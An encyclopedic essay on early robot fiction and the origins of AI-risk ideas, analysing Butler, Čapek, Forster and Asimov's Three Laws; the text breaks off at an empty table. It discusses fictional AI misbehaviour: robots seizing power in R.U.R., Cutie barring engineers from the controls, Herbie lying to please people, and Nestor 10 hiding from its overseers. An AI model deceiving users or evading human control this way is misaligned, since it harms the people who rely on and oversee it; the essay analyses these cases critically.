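# Artificial intelligence in science fiction of the 1940s and the origins of AI-risk concerns

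## Robot fiction before 1940 and the magazine Astounding

Between 1940 and the early 1950s, a small group of writers for American science fiction magazines published stories about thinking machines that go wrong, or that work perfectly but make people miserable. The best known are Isaac Asimov's robot stories, A. E. van Vogt's novel *The World of Null-A* and Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands". Asimov gave his robots built-in rules of conduct and looked for cases in which the rules fail. In van Vogt's novel, a machine examines citizens and assigns them their places in society. Williamson's robots protect people so thoroughly that they have almost nothing left to do.

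Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now study problems that look much like the ones in these stories. The claim that the concern began with the stories could mean that their writers had the ideas first or that later researchers got the ideas from them, and each meaning needs its own evidence. At least one of the ideas is older than the stories, since people were writing about machines taking over the world nearly eighty years before Asimov.

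*AI-risk concerns* are worries that capable machines could cause large-scale harm, or take control from people, through the goals they pursue. This excludes accidents such as a boiler explosion, because a boiler has no goals. A *misspecified goal* is an instruction that, carried out exactly, produces a result its author did not want. For example, suppose a couple going on holiday tell their house-sitter to keep the cat indoors whatever happens, and the kitchen catches fire. A human sitter would let the cat out because she knows the couple want it to be safe, but a machine that followed only the literal instruction would keep the door shut. A misspecified goal becomes an AI-risk concern when such a machine is in charge of a city and nobody can override it.

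### Butler, Čapek and Forster

On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer, wrote it after reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever and evolved through its usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection. He described the watch as a small, refined descendant of the thirteenth-century clock and suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argued that because people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity, "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

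Butler expected the machines that succeeded man to keep him as man keeps horses and dogs, without cruelty, and thought he would probably live better than in his wild state. He reasoned that machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all build the next generation, so the interests of the two races are inseparable. But he saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and they were already helping to make other machines. He then reversed himself and called for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. He added that if anyone thought this impossible, it proved that the servitude had begun.

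Butler was at least partly joking in the letter, which includes a solemn footnote on the bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. He expanded the piece for a London paper in 1865, and again for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that long ago destroyed its machines. Some reviewers took the machine chapters for an attack on Darwin. In a preface to the novel, Butler denied this, professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. He is therefore an unreliable advocate for this early case for machine succession, since he presented it as an example of bad reasoning. The case may still be a good one, and Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in 1951.

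In the next of these works, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the successors are made in a factory. Čapek, a Czech writer, finished the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York in 1922. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the English version of 1923, the robots are made from a substance that behaves like living matter, discovered by a physiologist called Rossum, and are not machines in the present sense. The factory kneads the substance in troughs, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves and veins on a mill. Each robot looks human, does the work of two and a half labourers and wears out within about twenty years. In fifteen years the price of a robot has dropped from ten thousand dollars to a hundred and fifty.

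The robots eventually kill everyone but a single builder. In the play, the managers, besieged in a drawing room, cannot agree on why. Dr Gall confesses that he secretly altered the "irritability" of a few hundred robots. Helena, the general manager's wife, says he did it because she begged him to give them souls. Busman, who runs the business side, calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and blames the number of robots instead. He attributes that number to the market, saying "It's the demand that controls the output." Gall has already told Helena that the universities petitioned for limits, that the shareholders refused, that governments wanted more robots for their armies, and that nobody had the courage to propose stopping. Busman's and Gall's remarks about the pressure to keep producing robots are closer to present-day complaints about competing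 AI companies than anything the robots do.

The robots want what human conquerors have wanted. Their leader, Radius, announces that he wants to be master over people, and later defends the massacre by citing the history books: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." He is not acting on a badly worded order. If anyone in the play has a misspecified goal, it is Domin, the general manager, who sets out to free humanity from labour, succeeds, and finds that people have stopped having children. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton had joined a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted on Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R.*).

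The machine in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) never rebels against the people who depend on it. They live alone in underground rooms, where buttons bring food, music, baths and conversation, and they consult a manual, the Book of the Machine, for everything else. Over the generations they lose the ability to live without the Machine. Each engineer has mastered only part of the instructions, and in all the world there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the Machine breaks down, nobody can repair it, and the inhabitants die.

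One scene in Forster's story goes beyond human dependence on the Machine. A young man named Kuno climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface, and the escaping air triggers the Mending Apparatus, a system of long white worms that closes gaps. The worms strip the hollow of everything movable, including brushwood and ferns, and drag Kuno down with it. They are doing routine maintenance, without malice, and Kuno happens to be among the loose objects. He complains that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so: "The Machine proceeds — but not to our goal." That sentence can be read as the modern worry about AI, though Forster never works out what the Machine's goal might be or how it came to have one. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* essay on Forster, most readers ignored the story for much of the twentieth century, so it would be rash to assume that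 the magazine writers learned this worry from him.

Losing control to machines was an old theme by 1940, but it is hard to find a designer in Butler, Čapek or Forster who foresees the danger, tries to write better instructions, and gets them slightly wrong.

### Robots with good hearts

The American pulps, cheap fiction magazines printed on wood-pulp paper, mostly kept Čapek's robot uprising but dropped his economic themes. Asimov, who grew up reading them, got tired of robots that existed to destroy their creators. He later called the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker the *Frankenstein complex*. The name slightly misrepresents Mary Shelley's novel, in which the creature turns on Victor Frankenstein only after Frankenstein abandons him.

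Two stories broke with the pattern just before Asimov did. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (*Astounding*, December 1938), two bachelors rebuild a household robot and give it emotions. Helen learns about love from romantic serials, falls for one of the men and marries him. She has her face altered so that she seems to age alongside him, and when he dies she asks his friend to destroy her and bury her with him. "I, Robot" (*Amazing Stories*, January 1939), by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder under their joint pen name Eando Binder, is the testimony of Adam Link, a robot whose inventor has brought him up much like a child. When a falling piece of iron kills the inventor, everyone assumes that Adam did it, and a mob comes after him. Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* in the house, understands how people see him, and prepares to switch himself off.

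Asimov said that Binder's story had caught his attention, and within months he was writing his own about a gentle robot nursemaid. (His 1950 collection shares the title of Binder's story, *I, Robot*, which the publisher chose over Asimov's objection.) Del Rey's and Binder's stories have an obvious weakness as answers to the Frankenstein complex, because Helen and Adam are safe only in that their authors made them good-hearted. Binder doesn't explain how a manufacturer could make ten thousand Adams and be sure that none were bad, which Asimov went on to treat as an engineering problem.

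### Campbell's magazine

*Astounding* began in January 1930 as an adventure pulp. John W. Campbell became its editor late in 1937, when he was 27, and kept the job until he died in 1971. He had studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at Duke University, and had written popular science fiction, some of it about machines that outlast or outgrow their builders. In 1938 he changed the magazine's name to *Astounding Science-Fiction*. His surveys showed that the readers were mostly young men, a large share of them with technical training or jobs, and they wrote in to argue about the science.

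Campbell asked his writers to take one invention as given and work out what would follow from it. He also gave them story ideas. Asimov, then a chemistry student at Columbia University, used to bring his manuscripts to the office and stay to talk. On one visit Campbell read him a line of Emerson's about the stars appearing one night in a thousand years and asked what would really happen. Asimov went home and wrote "Nightfall". The Three Laws of Robotics came out of a similar conversation in December 1940. Campbell wrote long letters to writers who lived further away. He repeatedly challenged writers to invent a creature that thinks as well as a human being but in a different way.

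The similarities among these stories may owe a lot to Campbell, an opinionated editor who bought work from all three writers, suggested plots and sent manuscripts back for changes. The stories are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread worry about machines than they would be if three writers in three countries had arrived at it separately. *Astounding* was also not a scientific journal. In May 1950, one issue before Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Campbell published L. Ron Hubbard's article launching Dianetics, the mental therapy out of which Scientology grew, and promoted it enthusiastically.

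Stories in Astounding could be very accurate when their writers had technical literature to work from. In March 1944 the magazine published "Deadline", in which Cleve Cartmill described a uranium bomb so well that counter-intelligence agents visited Campbell's office. Campbell could show that the physics came from open journals, which had freely published papers on uranium fission until 1940.

### What computers could do

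Writers of robot stories had no such literature. In 1940 the word "computer" still usually meant a person who did sums for a living. Bell Telephone Laboratories in New York had just put into service a calculator built from telephone relays that did only complex-number arithmetic. The most famous robot in America was Elektro, a seven-foot metal figure that Westinghouse showed at the New York World's Fair. It walked a few steps on command, smoked cigarettes and "talked" by playing gramophone records.

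The machines that followed were either secret or too late for the early stories. Konrad Zuse finished a programmable relay computer in Berlin in 1941, but almost nobody outside Germany knew of it. The British government kept Colossus, its electronic codebreaking machine of 1944, secret until the 1970s. The Harvard Mark I, which IBM built and Harvard unveiled in 1944, could do about three additions a second. In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a room-sized machine with some 18,000 vacuum tubes. It could do about 5,000 additions a second, but its operators had to replug cables and reset switches for each new problem. In June 1948 a small test machine at the University of Manchester became the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory, taking 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 262,144. None of these machines could hold a conversation, recognise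 a face or pursue anything like a goal, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955.

Asimov wrote his rules for robots four years before the public heard of ENIAC, and van Vogt's thinking machine also appeared in print before then. Neither man could have said how such a machine would work inside, but they did not need a computer to reason about orders, the people who give them, and what happens when someone follows an order literally. The table lists the main stories in order of first publication.

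| Date | Author | Story | First publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 | Isaac Asimov | "Reason" | *Astounding* | A robot that refuses to believe people made it |
| May 1941 | Isaac Asimov | "Liar!" | *Astounding* | A mind-reading robot that tells people what they want to hear |
| March 1942 | Isaac Asimov | "Runaround" | *Astounding* | A robot caught between two of its rules |
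| August–October 1945 | A. E. van Vogt | *The World of Null-A* | *Astounding* (serial) | A machine that assigns citizens their places |
| March 1946 | Murray Leinster (as Will F. Jenkins) | "A Logic Named Joe" | *Astounding* | A home computer that answers any question |
| September 1946 | Isaac Asimov | "Evidence" | *Astounding* | A politician who may be a robot |
| March 1947 | Isaac Asimov | "Little Lost Robot" | *Astounding* | A robot with part of its main safety rule missing |
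| July 1947 | Jack Williamson | "With Folded Hands" | *Astounding* | Robots that guard people from every possible harm |
| June 1950 | Isaac Asimov | "The Evitable Conflict" | *Astounding* | Machines that run the world economy |
| 1952 | Kurt Vonnegut | *Player Piano* | Book | Automation that leaves most people without useful work |

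## Asimov's Three Laws and how they work in "Runaround"

In May 1939, when he was nineteen, Asimov started a story about a robot nursemaid. Gloria, a little girl, is so attached to her robot, Robbie, that her worried parents send him away. On a trip to the city she sees him and runs to him, into danger, and Robbie saves her life. Campbell turned the story down because it was too much like "Helen O'Loy". Frederik Pohl, who edited the rival magazine *Super Science Stories*, printed it in September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", and Asimov later renamed it "Robbie".

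Robbie is as kind as Helen or Adam Link, but Asimov had a different reason for the kindness. Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, quotes a 1980 essay in which Asimov said he wanted robots who were "sympathetic because they couldn't help it". He thought engineers should build robots to safety standards, as they would any other machine. The 1940 story did not specify those standards.

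### Who thought of the Laws

Asimov dated the Laws to 23 December 1940, when he went to see Campbell with an idea for a story about a robot that could read minds. In Kirkus Reviews, Andrew Liptak describes the two men discussing what such a robot would do, until Campbell listed the rules it would have to follow: it couldn't hurt people, it had to obey orders, and it had to protect itself. *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009) summarises the account in Asimov's autobiography, in which Campbell made up the rules on the spot and counted them off on his fingers. Asimov used the mind-reading robot in "Liar!", where the First Law appears alone. All three Laws appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942.

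Asimov said that Campbell had invented the Laws. According to the novelist Greg Bear in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, Campbell replied that he had only abstracted them from principles already obvious in Asimov's stories. Their friend Randall Garrett later suggested that the Laws came out of a partnership between the two men, and Asimov enthusiastically adopted this version.

Campbell probably contributed more than he admitted. His claim can be partly checked, because by that December Asimov had written only two robot stories, "Robbie" and "Reason". "Robbie" fits the rule against harm well enough. "Reason" is an odd source for a rule of obedience, because its robot decides that inferior beings like the engineers could not have made him, and stops taking their orders. A character does remark that robots are guaranteed to be subordinate, and Asimov later pointed to this line as a hint of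 the Second Law. Asimov also revised both stories for *I, Robot* to mention the Laws, which makes Campbell's claim look better in the book than in the magazines.

Steve Carper, in Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics*, points to a third candidate, "Sidney, the Screwloose Robot", a farce by William P. McGivern in the June 1941 issue of *Fantastic Adventures*. Sidney's inventors need him to win a prize at a science convention, so they give him three laws, "You must be industrious, you must be efficient, you must be useful." Sidney turns out to be extremely lazy. He gets drunk on penetrating oil and agrees to work only when he falls in love with an inventor's sister. Because the story came out nine months before "Runaround", Carper suggests that Campbell or Asimov may have seen it and gone from one law to three.

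Asimov's date of December 1940 would rule this out, but it comes from an autobiography he published in 1979. There is other evidence against it. "Liar!" appeared a month before McGivern's story and already had the rule against harming people, which McGivern's laws don't include. (Carper finds the First Law earlier still, in "Reason", but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* places it in "Liar!".) McGivern's laws are also just instructions, which Sidney ignores for comic effect, whereas Asimov's robots can't ignore theirs. At most, Asimov could have taken the idea of having three laws from McGivern.

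### What the Laws require

People usually quote the Laws as they appear in *I, Robot*, which attributes them to a "Handbook of Robotics" from the year 2058. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or let one come to harm "through inaction". Under the Second Law, it "must obey the orders given it by human beings", except where these "would conflict with the First Law". Under the Third Law, it "must protect its own existence", as long as this "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

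The laws were worded slightly differently in the magazine version of March 1942. Rubin (2012), in *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 33*, quotes that version, in which one engineer recites the rules to another. A robot may not injure a human being "under any conditions", and the part about inaction follows as a corollary. The robot must also follow orders from "qualified human beings", whereas in the book it must obey any human being. Under the later wording, a robot's builder no longer has to decide who is qualified, but has to accept that anyone, including a burglar, can give the robot orders.

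Asimov said he got the clause about inaction from Arthur Hugh Clough's poem "The Latest Decalogue", a Victorian satire on the Ten Commandments. Clough's version of the commandment against killing adds that one "needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". Without the clause, a robot could stand by and watch somebody drown. In "Runaround", the clause is the only reason anyone survives.

Asimov did not think he deserved much praise for the Laws, because he considered them obvious. He wrote in 1981 that they apply "to every tool that human beings use". A tool should be safe to use, which is why a knife has a handle. It should do its job if it can do so safely. It should also survive being used, unless the job or the user's safety requires its destruction. A fuse, for example, protects a house by burning out. Asimov had already used this reasoning against the Frankenstein complex in 1964.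 *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine*, quotes him as writing that his robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

The idea that engineers would build safeguards into robots is a good answer to the pulp stories in which brilliant inventors did not think to fit an off switch. It is a weaker reason to expect that robots will be safe. A knife handle protects the cook by its shape alone, whereas a robot has to recognise a human being, foresee an injury and weigh it against an order, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. Engineers can take safeguards seriously and still get them wrong, and Asimov based plots on such failures throughout his career.

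### Seventeen miles to the selenium

Asimov put the Laws into a *positronic brain*, a device he invented for his robots. Physicists had discovered the positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart, only in 1932, and the word sounded advanced. Bear thinks Asimov was simply looking for a new way to describe very complicated circuitry. Asimov never explained how the circuits work, but he explained how the Laws operate inside them. Each Law sets up a "potential", a term from electricity, where a difference in potential drives a current. The strength of a Law's potential depends on the robot's design and its situation.

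In Asimov's *Runaround*, two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to reopen an abandoned mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. When the story begins, they have been there for twelve hours, and the photo-cell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing. The men need a kilogram of selenium to repair them. Donovan has sent Speedy, a new and very fast robot, to the nearest selenium pool, seventeen miles away, but after five hours Speedy has not returned. Donovan has plotted two hours of the robot's radio signal on a map, and the dots form a rough circle around the pool. If Speedy doesn't bring back the selenium, the men will slowly roast.

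They can't walk out and get him because their suits protect them from direct sunlight for only about twenty minutes. In the basement they find six huge robots that an expedition left behind ten years earlier. As an extra safeguard, these robots won't walk anywhere without a human on their shoulders. Powell guesses that the manufacturers added this to sell the public on safety when robots seemed likely to be banned on Earth. "It didn't help them," says Donovan. The men ride two of the robots through the mine tunnels to an exit about three miles from the pool. There they find Speedy staggering about and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. He thinks they are playing a game.

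Powell asks Donovan how he worded the order. Donovan had said that they needed some selenium, told Speedy where it was, and added "Go get it." It was a routine errand, so he gave the order without urgency, and the Second Law potential was weak. Powell then remembers that Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship" and that the company strengthened the Third Law in his model to protect its investment. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which combines with iron to form a volatile compound and so eats away at a robot. As Speedy gets closer, the danger grows and the Third Law drives him back more strongly, until at a certain distance it "exactly balances" the weak order. He circles the pool at that distance, and the conflict disrupts his brain, which is why he seems drunk.

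The men cannot strengthen the order because Speedy has stopped listening, so Donovan proposes increasing the danger to drive him back towards them. The station's laboratory has oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. They spend hours fetching it, then have the old robots throw two jars of it, which smash on the ground behind Speedy. He backs away from the fumes and runs towards the men. They turn for the shade, expecting him to follow, but when they look round he is slowing down and drifting back to his circle. Powell realises that they were "only establishing new equilibriums".

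Powell and Donovan have only the First Law left to try. Powell rides out into the sunlight, dismounts and walks on until he is too far from the shade to get back alone. He calls to Speedy that the sun will kill him. Speedy takes one step forward, stops and starts another song. The old robot comes after Powell without a rider and ignores his order to stay away, because a human being is in danger. Powell stumbles away from the slow old robot, still shouting for Speedy, who at last grabs him and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool, with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

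### Strict ranking and weighing

There are two ways to combine rules that can conflict. Under *strict ranking*, a higher rule always wins, however little is at stake under it. Librarians rank strictly when they shelve novels by the author's surname and use first names only to order authors who share a surname. Under *weighing*, each rule has a strength that varies with the situation, and a strong lower rule can balance a weak higher one. People weigh when they choose a flat by rent and distance from work, accepting a longer journey if the rent is low enough.

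The Laws are worded as a strict ranking, in which a robot may protect itself only where this doesn't conflict with an order. Speedy had an order, so by that wording he should have gone straight to the pool, using the Third Law only to choose the safest route. He circles the pool instead because the plot has him weigh the two Laws against each other. The magazine's blurb for the story, which Rubin also reproduces, went further and said that a robot must have "sense enough to disobey if the order would destroy it". This contradicts the Laws as worded.

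Powell's explanation partly reconciles them. He describes an ordinary robot that walks into danger. The Third Law sets up a potential that turns it back, but if someone has ordered it forward, the Second Law sets up a higher one and the robot goes on. On this account, the wording of the Laws summarizes how a robot behaves when its potentials have their usual strengths, and it stops being accurate when somebody changes those strengths.

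It is less clear whether the First Law is also weighed against the others, only much more heavily, or always overrides them. Powell says the other two "can't stand against it", and the old robot responds to his danger at once, against both its design and a direct order. But Speedy wavers, and Powell calls the plan desperate and isn't certain it will break the balance. He would have had less reason to worry if the First Law always overrode the others, although he might also have feared that Speedy was too far gone to notice the danger.

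### The balance in numbers

Asimov gives no figures, so the reconstruction below uses invented numbers to show why the robot gets stuck and why the oxalic acid doesn't help.

Suppose that the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 4, wherever he is. The danger pushes him away, and the push is strongest at the pool and fades to nothing five miles out. At a distance of r miles, up to five, it has a strength of

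10 × (1 − r/5).

He gets stuck where the push equals the pull, which is where 10 × (1 − r/5) = 4. Dividing by 10 gives 1 − r/5 = 0.4, so r = 3. If he strays out to four miles, the push falls to 2 and the order draws him in again. If he goes in to two miles, the push rises to 6 and drives him out. Wherever he starts, he ends up three miles from the pool. The points three miles from the pool form a circle, and nothing in either force prefers one of them to another. (Strictly speaking, a robot in balance ought to stand still. The numbers explain the ring but not why he runs round it, and Asimov doesn't really explain that either.)

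The oxalic acid adds to the danger. If the gas it produces raises the term in brackets by 0.2, the push becomes 10 × (1.2 − r/5). The balance point moves to r = 4, so Speedy moves a mile further out and the plan seems to have worked. As the gas disperses, the extra 0.2 disappears and he returns to three miles. A larger dose would have moved him further, but he would still have come back.

An order with a strength of 20 would have sent Speedy straight in, because the push away from the pool never exceeds 10, even at its edge. Powell says that by working on the Second and Third Laws they can only change the position of balance. With these numbers, that is true of small changes, but a strong enough order removes the balance altogether. Donovan in effect gives such an order at the end of the story, once Speedy has recovered enough to hear it.

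To see what each decision contributed, suppose also that the push reaches only 3 at the pool in a robot without the strengthened Third Law.

| | Ordinary Third Law (push of 3 at the pool) | Strengthened Third Law (push of 10 at the pool) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual order (4) | Robot reaches the pool | Robot gets stuck three miles out |
| Urgent order (20) | Robot reaches the pool | Robot reaches the pool |

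The failure occurs only when someone gives a casual order to a robot with the strengthened Third Law. The other three combinations of order and robot work. The company could have tested the new model with firm orders and found nothing wrong, and Donovan could have given casual orders to older robots for years without trouble, so each made a reasonable choice. The company had even mentioned the strengthened Third Law in its advance notices for the model, and Powell had read them, but he had no reason to think about them when Donovan sent a robot on an errand.

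Under strict ranking the numbers would make no difference, because any order would override any danger to the robot. That would probably have been better for everyone in this case. Speedy can run at about sixty miles an hour, so he might have been in and out of the gas within minutes. Instead he spent hours at the edge of it and came back limping. But strict ranking would also let a passer-by destroy a robot worth as much as a battleship by telling it to jump off a cliff, so the company had good reason to want a robot that hesitates. The trouble is that Speedy has nothing useful to do while he hesitates. A human messenger who found poison gas around the pool would have gone back to ask whether the selenium was worth the risk, and Donovan would have told him that it was.

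Speedy fails because of how his brain combines the order with his other rules. The order itself is not a misspecified goal, since the men would have had their selenium if he had carried it out exactly. Still, careful people wrote rules to prevent harm and the rules themselves produced it, a kind of failure that is hard to find in Butler, Čapek or Forster.

### An ordinary bug

It is fair to object that this story has little to do with AI-risk concerns, since apart from the robots and the setting it could be about any faulty machine. Speedy has a bug, as new models do, and Powell mentions on the last page that the robot hasn't yet been through its field tests. Two competent engineers diagnose the fault, try a fix that fails, try another that works, and get their selenium. Speedy has no wish to hurt anyone, and afterwards he can't stop apologising.

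This describes the story accurately, and Asimov would probably have taken it as a compliment. He had set out to write about machines that go wrong in the way machines do. In 1964 he argued for using knowledge as a barrier against the dangers of knowledge, rather than making "a retreat from knowledge". "Runaround" applies that idea to a single robot. Two men nearly die, but they survive by coming to understand the robot better.

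However, the story makes the fault easier to find and correct than it had to be. Powell can work out what is wrong with Speedy because he knows all three laws and how they interact. The fault affects only one robot, the men have several days to find it, and Speedy doesn't try to stop them from correcting him. Most importantly, the First Law is not part of the conflict, and Powell can risk his life relying on it because the company has not altered it. In "Little Lost Robot", published five years later, the company has removed part of the First Law.

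## What counts as harm and as human in Asimov's robot stories

Powell's gamble on Mercury depended on an unaltered First Law, but Speedy also had to recognise the figure in the spacesuit as a human being and understand that a man stranded in the sun was coming to harm. Neither was in doubt there, but the Laws don't define "human being" or "harm", and a robot can apply them only to what it knows and believes. Asimov based the plots of four other 1940s stories on gaps like these.

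### Hurt feelings in "Liar!"

"Liar!", published in Astounding Science-Fiction in May 1941, opens with worried staff meeting at U.S. Robots, the company that makes the positronic brain. Its newest robot, RB-34 or "Herbie", can read minds, and nobody knows why. The first thirty-three robots of the model were normal. Each brain takes 75,234 separate operations to build, and something must have gone wrong in one of them.

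"Liar!" introduced Susan Calvin, who appears in more of Asimov's stories than any other character. She is a robopsychologist, a specialist in how robots think. *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) presents the collected stories as her recollections at seventy-five, and in it she describes robots as "a cleaner, better breed than we are". In "Liar!" she is thirty-eight and secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe.

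Herbie finds physics textbooks too simple to be interesting and reads romantic novels to help him understand people. He tells Calvin that Ashe loves her and that the pretty blonde who visited Ashe is only his cousin, and Calvin starts wearing lipstick. Herbie tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will replace him. He finds no mistake in Bogert's calculations, then writes a page for Lanning supporting his objection to them.

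Ashe tells Calvin that he is going to marry the blonde. She stumbles off to find Herbie, who insists that she is dreaming. Lanning and Bogert then burst in and demand to know whether Lanning has resigned, but Herbie will not answer.

Calvin realizes what has happened and reminds the men of the law built into every robot. Bogert recites it: no robot may injure a human being "in any way", even on another human's orders. She asks what kind of injury that means. "Why — any kind," he replies. An ordinary robot applies the law only to physical injuries such as broken bones because it can't detect anything subtler. Herbie obeys the same law as the thirty-three robots before him, but he can also detect disappointment and wounded pride, so he counts them as injuries and tells people whatever they want to hear.

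Herbie's lies work as long as he talks to people one at a time. With both men in front of him, a yes would hurt Lanning and a no would hurt Bogert. Calvin then asks him what went wrong in his assembly. He knows the answer, but explaining it would humiliate two experts who could not work it out, and refusing would also hurt them because they want the solution and know he has it. He can't tell Calvin alone, since the men would know where she got it. He can't claim ignorance, as he did earlier, because he has just admitted in front of everyone that he knows. Calvin repeats the dilemma until he screams and collapses, and she says that he will never speak again.

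Herbie is trapped partly by two assumptions that aren't in the law against injury. He treats even the smallest injury as forbidden and won't accept a lesser one to avoid a greater. If he had weighed them, as Speedy weighs an order against a danger, he could have ended the dilemma by slightly embarrassing the two men. He also counts only the pain he would cause at the moment of answering, although the law doesn't specify when to count injury. Ashe was about to get married, so Calvin was bound to find out the truth within weeks, and Herbie could have read the wedding plans in Ashe's mind.

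The law as Bogert recites it has no clause about inaction. That clause first appeared ten months later, in "Runaround". On a strict reading, Herbie could have kept quiet without breaking the law, but Calvin persuades him that refusing to answer would itself be an injury.

### A robot that doesn't believe in Earth

A month before "Liar!", Astounding Science-Fiction (1941) published "Reason", in which Powell and Donovan work on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth and other planets. They assemble a new robot, QT-1 or "Cutie", to take over the station from its human crew. Cutie refuses to believe that they made him. He reasons that he thinks and therefore exists, and assumes that no being can create another superior to itself. Because men are soft, lose consciousness every night and depend on food for energy, he decides they can't be his creators. Everyone on the station serves the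 energy converter, so he concludes that it must be the Master who made them all.

Engineers Powell and Donovan try to change the robot's mind with evidence, but he explains all of it away. When they point to what he sees through the telescope, he says the telescope merely magnifies some dots to make it easier to aim the beam. He has read every book in the library and concluded that the Master wrote them to comfort inferior minds. The engineers spend three hours building another robot in front of him, and he congratulates them on putting together parts that the Master had created. UNC Charlotte's course notes *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* treat the quarrel as one between people who trust deduction and people who trust observation. Powell reaches much the same conclusion, saying that anyone can prove anything by logic if they choose the right postulates.

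By this time Cutie has converted the other robots and barred the two men from the control room. An electron storm is about to hit the beam to Earth, and a deviation of a hundredth of a "milli-second" of arc would burn hundreds of square miles. Cutie keeps the deviation within a ten-thousandth. He has never heard of a receiving station and says he was only keeping the dials at equilibrium, as the Master wished. Donovan still objects to leaving the station to a robot that doesn't believe in Earth, but Powell answers that it makes no difference what Cutie believes.

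Powell has a reasonable case. He points out that he and Donovan also only followed dials, instruments and graphs. The designers built the station so that level dials mean a steady beam. As long as that holds, a robot that worships level dials does the same work as an engineer who cares about Earth, and in this case does it better.

The difference would appear as soon as the dials stopped matching the beam. If a dial stuck, a human engineer could radio Earth to check, but Cutie would keep the faulty reading level even if the beam was burning Earth. If the receiving station caught fire and Earth asked for the power to be cut, he would probably dismiss the message as he dismissed the library. The engineers could not step in, because he had posted robots at their door. Only Cutie knew what the Master wanted, so nobody could rule out a new revelation. The storm tested none of this, and showed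 only that he could do the job well when that meant keeping the dials level.

When Asimov wrote the Laws into the story for the book, he also gave Powell a new explanation after the storm, so he must have felt that the ending needed more support. Powell says that Cutie disobeys because the First Law outranks the Second. Cutie can hold the beam steadier than the men can, so he has to keep them away from it to protect people on Earth, "whether he knows it or not".

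This explanation makes the story fit the Laws but is hard to believe. Speedy rescued Powell because he could tell that Powell was in danger, but Cutie would have to be protecting three billion people whose existence he denies, and Asimov suggests no way for a brain to do that. The explanation also makes Cutie's refusal to obey a sign that he is safe, and it would be risky for an engineer to get into the habit of interpreting disobedience that way. In both versions, Powell goes further and proposes sending new robots to learn the cult from Cutie before they take over other stations. He then hands the station over to his replacement without mentioning any of this, because he doesn't like the man.

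### Half of the First Law

Early in *I, Robot*, the father who bought Robbie assures his wife that a robot would stop working long before anything could alter its First Law. He calls harm from a robot "a mathematical impossibility". In "Little Lost Robot", later in the book, U.S. Robots has altered the law to suit a customer.

The customer is a government research station in the asteroids. Its staff sometimes work in gamma radiation, but too briefly to do them real harm. The radiation destroys positronic brains, however, and the robots kept ruining themselves by rushing in to rescue people. The company therefore supplied a few robots without the clause about inaction, so they may not harm a human being but don't have to prevent harm. Gerald Black, a physicist, loses his temper with one of them, Nestor 10, swears at him at length and tells him to go and lose himself. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding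 among 62 ordinary robots of the same model on a visiting cargo ship, and all 63 claim to be ordinary.

Donovan's casual order to Speedy was too weak, whereas Black's insulting order was too strong, which Shmoop's *I, Robot "Little Lost Robot" Summary* attributes to the cursing.

Calvin first wants the company to destroy all 63 robots, but it refuses because of the cost. She is alarmed partly because she thinks that any intelligent being resents taking orders from an inferior, and that robots are superior to people. "What makes him slavish, then? Only the First Law!" she says, in a passage that LitCharts' *Nestor 10 Quotes in I, Robot* reproduces. Bogert tells her that she has a Frankenstein complex. He may be right, since she offers no evidence that robots resent anything, although Nestor 10 later provides some.

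In Calvin's other argument, which doesn't depend on a robot's feelings, a modified robot holds a heavy weight above a man. The robot knows it is quick and strong enough to catch the weight again, so it can let go without harming him. But LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot* explains that once the robot has let go, gravity is the active agent, and the robot can change its mind and let the weight land. A weight falling five metres takes about a second to kill him. During that second the robot only fails to act, which its shortened law allows, whereas an ordinary robot would have to catch the weight.

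Bogert thinks Calvin's argument is a stretch of the imagination. It works only if the robot judges each step separately, by what it intends at that step. Most courts would treat dropping a weight on a man and not catching it as one act of killing, but nothing in the shortened law requires the robot to judge the sequence as a whole. The company had removed the clause to save robots from gamma rays, apparently without considering what else the clause prevented.

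Interviews don't reveal which robot is Nestor 10, so Calvin turns to experiments, looking for a situation in which it will behave differently from the other 62. In each experiment, a weight falls towards a person in a chair and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment.

| What lies between the robots and the chair | What Calvin expects to expose Nestor 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
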